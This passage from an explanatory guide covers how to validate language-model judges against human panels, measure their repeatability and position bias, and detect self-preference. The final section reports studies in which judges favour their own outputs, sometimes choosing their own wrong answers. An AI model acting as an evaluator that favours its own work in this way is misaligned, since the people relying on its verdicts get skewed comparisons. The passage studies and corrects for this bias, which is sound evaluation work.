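Guerdan and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when they used five commercial models to rate the toxicity of text. The usual methods selected a judge that performed up to 34% worse than the one selected by their method, which allows a text to have several reasonable ratings. Toxicity ratings differ from preferences between stories, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

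A weak preference for shorter stories may also matter to the company, because its customers might share it. The company could therefore ask readers to choose a story from each pair and then say whether the other choice would also be reasonable. It could report the judge's agreement with readers on all pairs and, separately, on the pairs where most readers consider only one choice reasonable.

### Leaving out one rater at a time

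An evaluator can't decide from an agreement rate alone whether a judge is good enough to use. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose the alt-test, which compares the model with each rater in turn and gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three raters, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

Suppose three readers, Ana, Ben and Cara, judge the same 100 pairs of stories, with no ties allowed. The evaluator leaves out Ana and checks, for each pair, whether she or the model agrees with more of the other two readers. If Ben, Cara and the model choose the left story and Ana chooses the right, the model agrees with more of them. If Ben and Cara disagree, Ana and the model each agree with one of them, so they score equally. The evaluator then repeats this, leaving out Ben and then Cara.

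Suppose three readers, Ana, Ben and Cara, and a model each judge the same 100 pairs. The readers are unanimous in 60 pairs, and the model contradicts them in 12 of these, so in those 12 each reader is closer to the other two than the model is. In the other 40 pairs, one reader disagrees with the other two. The model sides with the majority against Ana in 14 pairs, against Ben in nine and against Cara in four. The model is therefore at least as close to Ben and Cara as Ana is in 88 of the 100 pairs (all but the 12), and Ana is at least as close to them as the model is in 86 (all but the 14).

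People cost more than models, so Calderon and colleagues subtract a margin from each rater's rate. They suggest 0.20 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.10 for crowdworkers. A paired *t*-test then shows whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the reduced one:

*t* = (rater's rate − model's rate − margin) / standard error of the difference

For Ana, with a margin of 0.15, the test statistic is (0.86 − 0.88 − 0.15) / 0.051 = −3.3, which gives a p-value of 0.0006. Testing three readers gives the model three chances to win by luck, so the evaluator applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which sorts the p-values and compares them with stricter limits.

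| Reader left out | Reader's rate | Model's rate | p-value | Limit | Does the model win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.0006 | 0.009 | Yes |
| Ben | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.005 | 0.018 | Yes |
| Cara | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.039 | 0.027 | No |

The model passes because it wins against at least half of the readers. But it beat Ben only because of the margin, since Ben was closer to the other readers than the model was. With the same verdicts, the model would win none of the three comparisons at a margin of 0.10 and all of them at 0.20. An evaluator should therefore choose the margin before seeing the verdicts and explain the choice.

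Passing the test shows that the model is not much worse than most of the raters, but some users of the test have claimed more. *From Directions to Regions* (2026), which used it on sets of 58 and 29 items, describes one model as having "significantly outperformed" the people and another as "statistically indistinguishable" from them. The first claim would need a margin of zero, and the second would need an equivalence test, which a model can also fail by agreeing with people too well.

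Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. No model passed on MT-Bench, the set of chatbot answers on which GPT-4 had agreed with people as often as people agreed with one another. Its items had only about two raters each, so leaving one out usually left a single person to compare with. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) reports a pairwise test in which Gemini 3 Flash and three graduate students compared 50 pairs of technical descriptions. With a margin of 0.15, the model won against all three students.

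A judge can also pass by giving the same answer every time. In SummEval, the experts' majority grade for consistency was 5 in 89% of cases, so a judge that always answered 5 would pass. The same could happen to the company if readers preferred the new version in 90% of pairs, because a judge that always chose the new version would agree with readers about as often as they agreed with one another. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rarer verdicts, which here would be the pairs where readers preferred the old version.

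### When raters judge different items

The alt-test needs raters who have judged many of the same items, which is rare in large online panels. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by checking how much agreement a panel loses when a model replaces one person.

A computer draws items at random, with replacement, and picks three human verdicts for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these verdicts, replaces one verdict per item with the model's, and calculates alpha again. The permitted loss depends on how much the people disagree:

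margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel)

If the human alpha is 0.40, the margin is 0.06, so alpha with the model must stay above 0.34. The procedure runs 300 times, and the model passes if alpha drops by less than the margin in at least 95% of the runs.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With one standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). With the best of up to five kinds of prompt for each judge, they passed in 95 (47%). The higher figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best prompt on the same items used for the test, and some prompts may have come out best partly by luck.

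The results depended heavily on the dataset. Every judge passed on star ratings of restaurant reviews, and none passed on ratings of how persuasive a text is. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets.

About 100 items were often enough. Models that passed with 300 items needed 115 on average, though this average leaves out the models that failed. Choices between two options need more items. In simulations with 200 items, models that were more accurate than people passed 82% of the time when there were two possible verdicts and at least 98% of the time when there were four or more. The company should therefore plan for more than 100 pairs if it doesn't allow ties.

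### Preferences are the hardest case

Five of the datasets contain preferences between generated outputs, the kind of judgement the company needs. The table shows alpha for three people and for two people plus Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| What people compared | Possible verdicts | Three people | Two people and Gemini | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 5 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Images | 2 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
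| Landing pages | 2 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Videos | 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Synthetic speech | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Gemini agreed with the people slightly more than they agreed with one another in every row, but in the last four rows this means little. Three verdicts on an item form three pairs, two of which include the model's. If the model guesses, only the human pair still agrees more than chance would predict, so alpha falls to about a third of its value. For landing pages it would fall from 0.12 to 0.04, a loss of 0.08, which is within the margin of 0.09, so a model that guessed could pass if there were enough items. In the simulations, a guessing model never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when the human alpha was below 0.05.

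Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2, which rules out four of the five preference datasets. If its readers agree less than that, the company should first find out why, for example by showing them some pairs twice. If their tastes consistently differ, no single judge can stand in for all of them.

The two tests also disagreed in 26 of 94 cases across nine datasets that suited both. On irony detection, the newer test passed nine models and the alt-test passed none. Without known correct answers, nobody can tell which test was right.

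### What a pass leaves open

Both tests check whether a model can replace one rater, but the company wants to know which version wins. A judge whose errors mostly favour one version can reverse the result and still pass the alt-test, which ignores the direction of errors. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cara, the model disagreed with the majority in 25 pairs. If 20 of those errors favoured the old version and 5 favoured the new one, the new version's wins would fall from 55 to 40. The company therefore also has to compare the model's win rate with the human one, and can use some human verdicts to correct the model's.

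A model can also pass while ignoring a minority. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always gives the majority verdict gets a perfect score on their measure. If four of five readers enjoy violent stories and one can't stand them, a judge that always sides with the four matches the rest of the panel at least as closely as the reader it replaces. Omar and colleagues simulated panels with a large and a small group of raters whose views differed. Models that followed the small group rarely passed when the large group dominated, even when those models made fewer errors than people did.

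Omar and colleagues looked for the same problem in 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four models passed when the test drew raters from the whole panel, but only one passed in all 13 groups when the researchers tested raters separately by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and one of them also failed in two other groups. All these failures were narrow, and 13 tests give a model many chances to fail by bad luck, so the results justify collecting more ratings from those groups but don't prove that the models misjudge their views. A company with five readers can't run this check, which needs at least three raters from each group on every item.

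Neither test can show that the people are right. In one dataset, people named the object in a photograph and were right 94% of the time, so agreeing with them was a good sign of accuracy. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Crowdworkers are much less reliable when they check confident writing for factual errors, as Hosking and colleagues found. A judge that overlooks the same errors would agree with the crowdworkers and could pass. A company that offers diet advice can test for this by inserting known errors into some of the answers and counting how many the panel and the judge each find.

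## Does a judge keep its verdict when asked again or in the other order?

Tests that compare a model judge with a panel usually take one verdict per pair from the judge. The judge might give a different verdict if it were called again with the same prompt or shown the two outputs in the other order. People can be inconsistent in the same ways, but a panel has time to see only a few pairs twice. Model calls are cheap enough to run these checks on every pair.

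### Repeats, flips and lean

An evaluator should measure repeatability, flip rate, and net lean separately. Repeatability is how often the judge gives the same verdict when given the same prompt again. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the outputs swap places. To find the net lean, the evaluator calculates the share of verdicts across both orders that favor the output shown first, then measures how far that share is from 50%.

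Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of stories in both orders. It picks the same story both times in 70 pairs, whichever story comes first in 15, and whichever comes second in the other 15. Its flip rate is 30%, but it has no net lean toward either position, because it chose the first-shown story in 70 + 30 = 100 of its 200 verdicts. If it had picked the first-shown story both times in all 30 pairs where its choice changed, the flip rate would still be 30%, but the first-shown story would have won 130 of 200 verdicts (65%), a net lean of 15 points above an even split.

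The difference matters if the company always shows its new version in the same position. Suppose the new version wins 42 of the 70 pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict.

| Direction of the 30 flips | New version's wins if always shown first | If always shown second | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 towards each side | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| All 30 towards the first side | 72 | 42 | 57 |

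In this example, the judge favors one position enough that the order alone decides which version comes out ahead. Averaging the two orders removes this bias, but the new version then scores 57% rather than the 60% it won among pairs where the verdict stayed the same in both orders, because each pair with a flipped verdict counts as half a win for each version.

A graded verdict allows a finer separation. Suppose the judge answers on a scale from −3 to +3, where a positive number favours the output shown first. The forward verdict comes from showing the new version first, and the reverse verdict from showing it second. Then

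preference for the new version: *q* = (forward − reverse) / 2

effect of position: *b* = (forward + reverse) / 2

If the forward verdict is +3 and the reverse verdict is +1, then *q* is 1 and *b* is 2. The judge favoured the first-shown story both times, so plain choices would have counted as a flip. The grades show a mild preference for the new version. The formula assumes that position adds the same amount in both orders, which fails when a verdict reaches the end of the scale.

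Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, build the same idea into a statistical model of human and model verdicts. They prove that a judge's preference for an output can be separated from its lean towards the first position only with verdicts from both orders, because in a single order a strong preference for the first output looks identical to a strong position lean.

### Asking the same question again

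Language models normally choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0, the model always picks the most probable word, although the servers that run it can still introduce small variations.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge the same pair of answers to each of 29 questions 50 times at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on that question. The average was 2.9% on 14 of the questions and 23.6% on the other 15. At a temperature of 0, the overall average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers across the 50 repeats, so the order probably caused some of the differences in verdict.

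The study then estimated how many repeated calls it takes for their majority verdict to match the majority of all 50. Averaged over all questions, a single call matched it 86.6% of the time, three calls about 90% and 11 calls 95%. On the 15 less stable questions, it took 15 calls to reach 90%. These questions need more calls because, if a judge chooses between two options and its calls are independent, the chance that a majority vote gives its usual verdict depends on how often a single call gives that verdict.

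| Share of single calls that give the usual verdict | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 75% | 84% | 97% | over 99% |
| 55% | 57% | 63% | 76% |

The judge has almost no preference between the two outputs in pairs like those in the last row, so calling such a pair a tie describes its verdicts better than the result of a 51-call vote does.

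Repeats are also a poor way to make a win rate more precise. If the correlation between repeated verdicts on a pair is 0.9, the design effect for 11 calls is 1 + 10 × 0.9 = 10, so the 11 calls give as much information as 1.1 independent calls. The company would learn more from new prompts. Repeats are useful when it needs the right verdict on a particular pair, or wants to know how much of the flip rate comes from randomness.

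In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found much lower repeatability. They ran three open-weight models three times each on 761 comparisons from MT-Bench, with ties allowed. Krippendorff's alpha across each judge's runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the comparisons.

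Haldar and Hockenmaier also tested two remedies on a simpler task, deciding whether a summary is consistent with its article. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy against human labels by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0, which switches off the random choice of words, lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with an average run. These losses were no larger than one standard deviation between runs, so they could easily be chance, although Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that the setting hurts performance. The safer conclusion is that it makes verdicts repeatable without making them more accurate.

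### Repeatable verdicts that depend on the order

Random variation alone does not explain why judges change their verdicts when the answers swap places. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 judges with over 150,000 judgements on MT-Bench and DevBench, a benchmark for software development. GPT-4o almost always gave the same verdict when it saw an identical prompt again, but it changed its verdict on 24% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers were swapped. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate on MT-Bench, at 18%.

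The other judges are less repeatable than their scores make them look. Shi and colleagues measured repeatability as the share of three calls that returned the most common verdict, so a judge that picked one of two answers at random would score 0.75 on average. They describe capable judges as generally scoring above 0.85, but a judge that scores 0.85 gives the same verdict all three times on only 55% of pairs.

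The strength and direction of position bias varied from task to task. Claude 3 Haiku changed its verdict on 43% of MT-Bench pairs and 77% of DevBench pairs, and it strongly favoured the second answer on DevBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured neither position much on MT-Bench but favoured the second answer on DevBench. An evaluator therefore can't take a judge's bias from a published table and subtract it from the results of a different task.

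Norman and colleagues measured repeatability and flips for 17 of their judges, all at a temperature of 0. The table shows eight of them. Repeatability is Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs on MT-Bench.

| Judge | Repeatability | Flip rate on MT-Bench | Flip rate on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
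| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges, but it also had the highest flip rate on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as repeatable and flipped less than a fifth as often.

Norman and colleagues also report a net lean for all 21 judges, defined as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first answer. It ranges from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. They single out Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125) as highly repeatable but biased. But without ties, a lean of 0.192 would require a flip rate of at least 38%, twice the 18.9% they report for Qwen on the same benchmark. Ties may explain the mismatch, since a judge that often calls ties could seem to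 lean even if it treats both positions alike. Even without the lean figures, the flip rates show that repeatable judges can depend on the order.

### The place next to the article

When a judge compares summaries, the prompt also contains the article, and the article's position matters. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, each in about a tenth of the article's length. Four judges then compared every pair of summaries of the same article, 1,200 pairs in all, in both orders and without a tie option. The article came before the two summaries in one layout and after them in the other.

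| Judge | Place of the article | Picked the first summary both times | Picked the second both times | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 7.2% | 25.5% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 10.2% | 35.8% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27% |
| GPT-5-mini | After | 8.4% | 40.2% | 49% |
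| GPT-OSS-120b | Before | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | After | 11.3% | 12.3% | 24% |

In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, meaning the first summary when the article came before both and the second when it came after. DeepSeek's preferred position switched when the article moved. Putting the article first nearly halved GPT-5-mini's flip rate but raised DeepSeek's from 33% to 53%, so neither layout reduces flips for every judge.

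When the article came before the summaries, nearly all of DeepSeek's flips favored the summary shown first. A judge that guessed at random would also have a flip rate near 50%, because it would pick the same position in both orders for about half of the pairs, but its flips would be split about evenly between the two positions.

Repeating identical prompts helps separate randomness from the effect of order. Zarei and colleagues did this on 50 of the articles, with the article placed after the summaries. GPT-4o-mini changed only 1.6% of its verdicts between identical calls, so almost all of its 46% flip rate came from the order. GPT-OSS-120b changed 14.9%. Even if order had no effect, about 15% of its verdicts would change between the two calls for a pair, which accounts for more than half of its 24% flip rate. Its flips in that layout were almost evenly split between the first and second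 positions. An evaluator who reports a flip rate should also report how often verdicts change between identical calls.

GPT-4o-mini's lean can vary considerably with the task. Norman and colleagues report a mild lean of 4.7 points on chatbot answers. On summaries with the article last, the table above gives a lean of (35.8 − 10.2) / 2 = 12.8 points towards the second position. Zhang and colleagues also found systematic order effects when GPT-4o-mini compared summaries from SummEval in both orders.

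### Why order decides close pairs

Separating preference from position suggests why the same judge can look fair on one set of pairs and biased on another. Its choice changes with the order whenever the effect of position is larger than its preference. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 points to whichever story comes first. If it prefers the new version by 2 points, the first story's score minus the second's is +2.5 when the new version comes first and −1.5 when it comes second, so the judge picks the new version both times. If it prefers the new version by only 0.2 points, the differences are +0.7 and +0.3, so it picks whichever story comes first.

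The flip rates on JudgeBench fit this account. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, which often can't tell which answer is correct, flipped about three times as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually can tell which answer is correct, and they flipped less often.

Other evidence for the account is weaker than it appears. Shi and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when one model's answers were much better than the other's. But they measured the difference in quality by the judges' own win rates and counted each flip as half a win for each model. If a judge flips on 80 of 100 pairs, neither model can win more than 20 + 40 = 60, so the measured difference has to be small. The calculation therefore produced part of the relation between flips and close quality.

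Zarei and colleagues tested whether judges flip more often on pairs of similar summaries. On a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, pairs with flipped verdicts averaged 0.876 and pairs with consistent verdicts 0.868, a negligible difference. The researchers argue that nearly all their pairs were so similar that order could decide any of them. That is plausible, but two summaries can have similar meanings even if one omits the main finding, and no person judged how close the summaries were in quality. A direct test would have several people compare the same pairs and check whether the language-model judge flips mostly on the pairs they disagree on.

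Identical outputs are a poor substitute for outputs of similar quality when testing for position bias. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (a different paper from the one by Shi and colleagues), showed five judges 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. None favoured either position by more than four percentage points, and Soumik calls position bias negligible. But a judge can easily recognise identical texts and call a tie, and it has no such obvious reason to do so when two different stories are about equally good. The company will have many pairs of that second kind when it compares two versions of the same model.

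### Judging in both orders

The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts conflict, as Zheng and colleagues did in 2023. Soumik tested this on 400 MT-Bench pairs and found that it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the 20 combinations of judge and remedy tested. With a rubric and step-by-step reasoning added, the gain was 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points, so judging in both orders was probably not the main cause of its improvement.

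Some of the improvement may also come from the many MT-Bench pairs that people called ties, because counting a flipped verdict as a tie makes the judge agree with them on some of those pairs.

On pairs with a clear winner, the same rule of recording a tie when the verdict flips can only lower the judge's score. Soumik counts a tie as wrong whenever people named a winner. If a judge picks the better answer in one order and the worse one in the other, a single call is right half the time, but a tie is never right. The loss can be as much as half the flip rate, which would be up to 19 points for GPT-4o-mini on JudgeBench and only about one point for Claude Opus 4.6.

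This loss doesn't matter if the company only needs a win rate, because counting each tie as half a win gives exactly the average of the win rates from the two orders. If it needs a winner for each pair, for example to choose stories for publication, it can send the flipped pairs to human readers.

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. The evaluator can instead judge each pair once, showing the new version first in a randomly chosen half of the pairs. Any preference the judge has for the first or second position then cancels out on average, but the evaluator can't see which verdicts depend on the order. The evaluator could judge most pairs once and perhaps 100 in both orders to estimate how often the verdict changes when the order is swapped.

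### Letting the judge call a tie

A tie option lets the judge avoid choosing when it sees no difference, but it doesn't reliably reduce disagreement between the two orders. When Zarei and colleagues added "Equal" to their plain question about which summary was better, that disagreement rose in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. A tie option is still useful for measuring how often a judge considers two outputs equal, which Zhang and colleagues prove cannot be learned from forced choices alone.

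With the article first, GPT-5-mini picked the same position in both orders in 12.8% of pairs, down from 27.1%. But in another 26.4% it picked a winner in one order and "Equal" in the other, for a total disagreement of 39.2%. DeepSeek answered "Equal" in only one of 1,200 pairs in that layout, yet its disagreement rose from 53% to 70%. Just having the option in the prompt seems to have made DeepSeek choose the first position more often.

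The tie option worked better with a step the researchers call reflection. The judge first assesses each summary on its own for consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. It then compares the two summaries on each criterion, with both assessments in the prompt. The judge uses the same assessments for both orders, so the order of the summaries cannot affect the assessments.

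Adding reflection and a tie option to criterion-by-criterion judging reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. The improvement over a single plain forced choice would be smaller, because splitting the question into criteria had itself increased disagreement in seven of the eight combinations.

| Judge and place of the article | Disagreement, plain forced choice | Disagreement, by criterion with neither remedy | Disagreement, by criterion with both | Same winner in both orders, with both |
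|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, before | 53% | 40% | 18% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, after | 33% | 38% | 13% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini, before | 28% | 74% | 36% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini, after | 46% | 82% | 36% | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini, before | 27% | 40% | 18% | 15% |
| GPT-5-mini, after | 49% | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, before | 25% | 33% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, after | 24% | 34% | 12% | 24% |

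The combination reduced disagreement by 21% to 66% compared with the plain forced choice in seven of the eight rows. It did worse in the remaining row, GPT-4o-mini with the article first.

The last column shows that the improvement came with few clear winners. The judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, because they called a tie both times in 51% to 67%. Most ties were on fluency and coherence, where modern summaries differ little. On informativeness, which depends on the facts each summary includes, the median disagreement was still 43%, compared with 4% on fluency.

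The judges also differed in how trustworthy their remaining winners were. When GPT-4o-mini named a winner in both orders, it picked the same position rather than the same summary 42% to 51% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. For DeepSeek and GPT-OSS-120b, the figure was 7% to 21%. Zarei and colleagues collected no human verdicts, so it is unknown whether people would also have called the tied pairs equal.

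The company could try the method on its own stories, with criteria that suit fiction, and report how often each judge picks the same winner in both orders, picks opposite winners, declares a tie in only one order, or declares a tie in both. It should then compare the winners and ties with its readers' verdicts before adopting the method.

### Preferences that go in a circle

A judge can be consistent on every pair and still fail to produce a ranking if it prefers story A to B, B to C and C to A. This can happen when the judge weighs different qualities in different comparisons, such as plot in one and style in another.

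Position bias can also make a judge's verdicts circular when the judge has no preference among the stories. Suppose a judge always picks the story shown first, and the evaluator shows A before B, B before C and C before A. The judge then picks A over B, B over C and C over A. An evaluator who wants to know whether the judge's preferences themselves are circular first has to remove the verdicts that change when the order is reversed.

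Zarei and colleagues looked for circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) among the four summaries of each article, which form four groups of three, or 800 groups in total. They kept only groups in which the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of these were circular for any combination of judge and layout, and four of the eight combinations had none. Random choices would be circular 25% of the time, so the preferences that stayed the same in both orders were very coherent.

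But the filter removed more than half of the 800 groups for every judge. It left only 117 for DeepSeek with the article first, and at most 365 for any judge. The removed groups probably had the closest summaries, where circles are most likely, so the low rate applies mainly to clear differences. This is another reason for the company to compare its two versions directly instead of through a common rival.

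## Do judges favour their own outputs?

Judging every pair in both orders cancels out a bias towards one position, but not a bias towards one system's writing. The second bias is a particular concern when the judge wrote one of the two outputs. Suppose the company builds the new version of its story model on a commercial language model, then uses the same model as the judge. If the judge prefers the new version in 70% of pairs, it may be favouring its own text, or the new version's stories may be better.

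Readers' verdicts on the same pairs help separate these explanations. If the judge prefers the new version in 70% of pairs and readers prefer it in 60%, the judge favours it by ten points more than its quality warrants. Only this excess can be self-preference, and some of it may have another cause. If unrelated judges prefer the new version in 67% of pairs, seven of the ten points come from something that model judges in general favour, such as length, and only three are specific to this judge. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracts both the human scores and the other judges' average in this way. Most studies lack human verdicts on enough pairs, so they use a substitute measure of quality, and their conclusions depend heavily on which one they choose.

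### Recognition and preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) was the first attempt to find out why judges favour their own outputs. Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person. In a separate task, it had to identify which of the two summaries it had written.

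If two models judged by the same standard, the shares they gave themselves against each other would add up to 100%. For example, if one gave itself 60%, the other would give itself 40%. For each pair of models, the shares added up to more than 100%. This could be favouritism, but it could also happen if each model writes the kind of summary it rates highly.

GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so with over 90% accuracy, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly in proportion. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels or picking the longer summary, showed the same relationship between recognition and preference. This suggests that preference follows recognition and is not a side effect of training.

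In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its author, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the labels swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary wrongly labelled as their own. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2. The XSUM result shows that a label can change a verdict, but judges normally see no labels. Panickssery and colleagues present their results as evidence for a causal link, not proof, and they had no independent measure of summary quality.

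### When the judge deserves to win

Questions with known answers make it possible to check whether a judge's preference for its own output is deserved. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, factual knowledge and programming. Where exactly one answer in a pair was correct, they counted a judge's vote for its own answer as deserved if that answer was correct and harmful if it was wrong.

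Suppose there are 100 such pairs, and the judge's own answer is correct in 90. The judge picks its own answer in 88 of those 90 pairs and in eight of the other ten. Of its 96 votes for its own answer, 88 (92%) are correct. But it also picks its own answer in 80% of the pairs where the other answer should have won.

Models that answered more questions correctly were generally better judges, and their votes for themselves were mostly justified. But on maths and factual questions, they were also more likely to pick their own answer when it was wrong. Qwen2.5-72B was one of the strongest judges in the study. In maths, about 97% of its votes for itself were justified, but when its answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time.

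Because stories have no correct answer, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures self-preference against the combined verdict of three unrelated models. It subtracts the win rate those models give a judge from the win rate the judge gives itself. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a 52.3% win rate against a Llama model of similar size, while the three models gave it 54.5%, so it slightly underrated itself. In a check on 100 pairs, the three models' verdicts matched human ones 74% of the time, and the win rates were close, at 66% and 63%.

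A judge can score high on this measure because it is incompetent rather than biased. The smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B, overrated itself by 41.7 points against a model about 140 times its size. But a judge that guesses picks its own answer about 50% of the time, so it would get the same score if its answers deserved to win only about 8% of the time. The 86% for the larger Qwen model has a similar weakness, because a judge that got a maths problem wrong may fail to spot the same mistake in anyone's answer.

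### Someone else's wrong answer

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) added the missing comparison, which is how often a judge picks another model's wrong answer to the same question. Suppose a judge gets 100 questions wrong that another model gets right, and it picks its own wrong answer 40 times when shown both. The evaluator then replaces the judge's answers with a third model's wrong answers to the same questions, and the judge picks those 36 times. Only the four-point difference can be self-preference. The other 36 points measure how often the judge fails to recognise the better answer, regardless of who wrote the worse one.

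The researchers applied this control to four earlier studies, including the three above. The table shows some of the results, with votes measured as the average probability the judge assigned to each choice.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
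| Gemma 2 9B, general requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 42.4% | 39.3% | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, general requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The smallest Qwen model was evidently guessing. The larger one did favour its own wrong maths answers, but by much less than the raw rate suggests.

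The control is weakest for the GPT-4 result, which looks like a strong refutation of the 2024 finding. The replacement summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers matched them to GPT-4's summaries only in that GPT-5 had judged both worse than the same reference summary. One could still be much better than the other, so GPT-4 may have been right to prefer the newer models' summaries to its own.

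### How much of the earlier evidence survives

The paper's abstract and introduction give incompatible explanations of its main figure, 89.6%. According to the abstract, the results that remain statistically significant cover 89.6% of all self-preference. The introduction attributes that share of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. The published results support the introduction. In the example with 40 and 36 votes, the control removes 36/40, or 90%, of the raw rate. The average share removed across the 50 combinations of judge and dataset outside the two news collections is 89.6%.

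The figure therefore does not mean that 89.6% of earlier findings were false. It also combines opposite results. Where a judge was harder on its own answers than on others', the control removed more than 100%, which offsets cases where real favouritism remained. Across the same 50 results, judges gave on average 38.8% of their votes to their own worse answers, 4.8 percentage points more than to other models' worse answers. The excess was statistically significant in 28 of all 54 combinations, including the news summaries.

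Most of the largest excesses came from large models. Roytburg and colleagues also ran the test using only cases where the judge and the other model had reached the same wrong final answer. Three of the 11 judges still favoured their own version, by 8 to 13 points, and all three had at least 32 billion parameters. The other eight showed no excess. A shared wrong answer therefore can't explain all of the effect in those three judges, though the reasoning that led to the answer may still have mattered.

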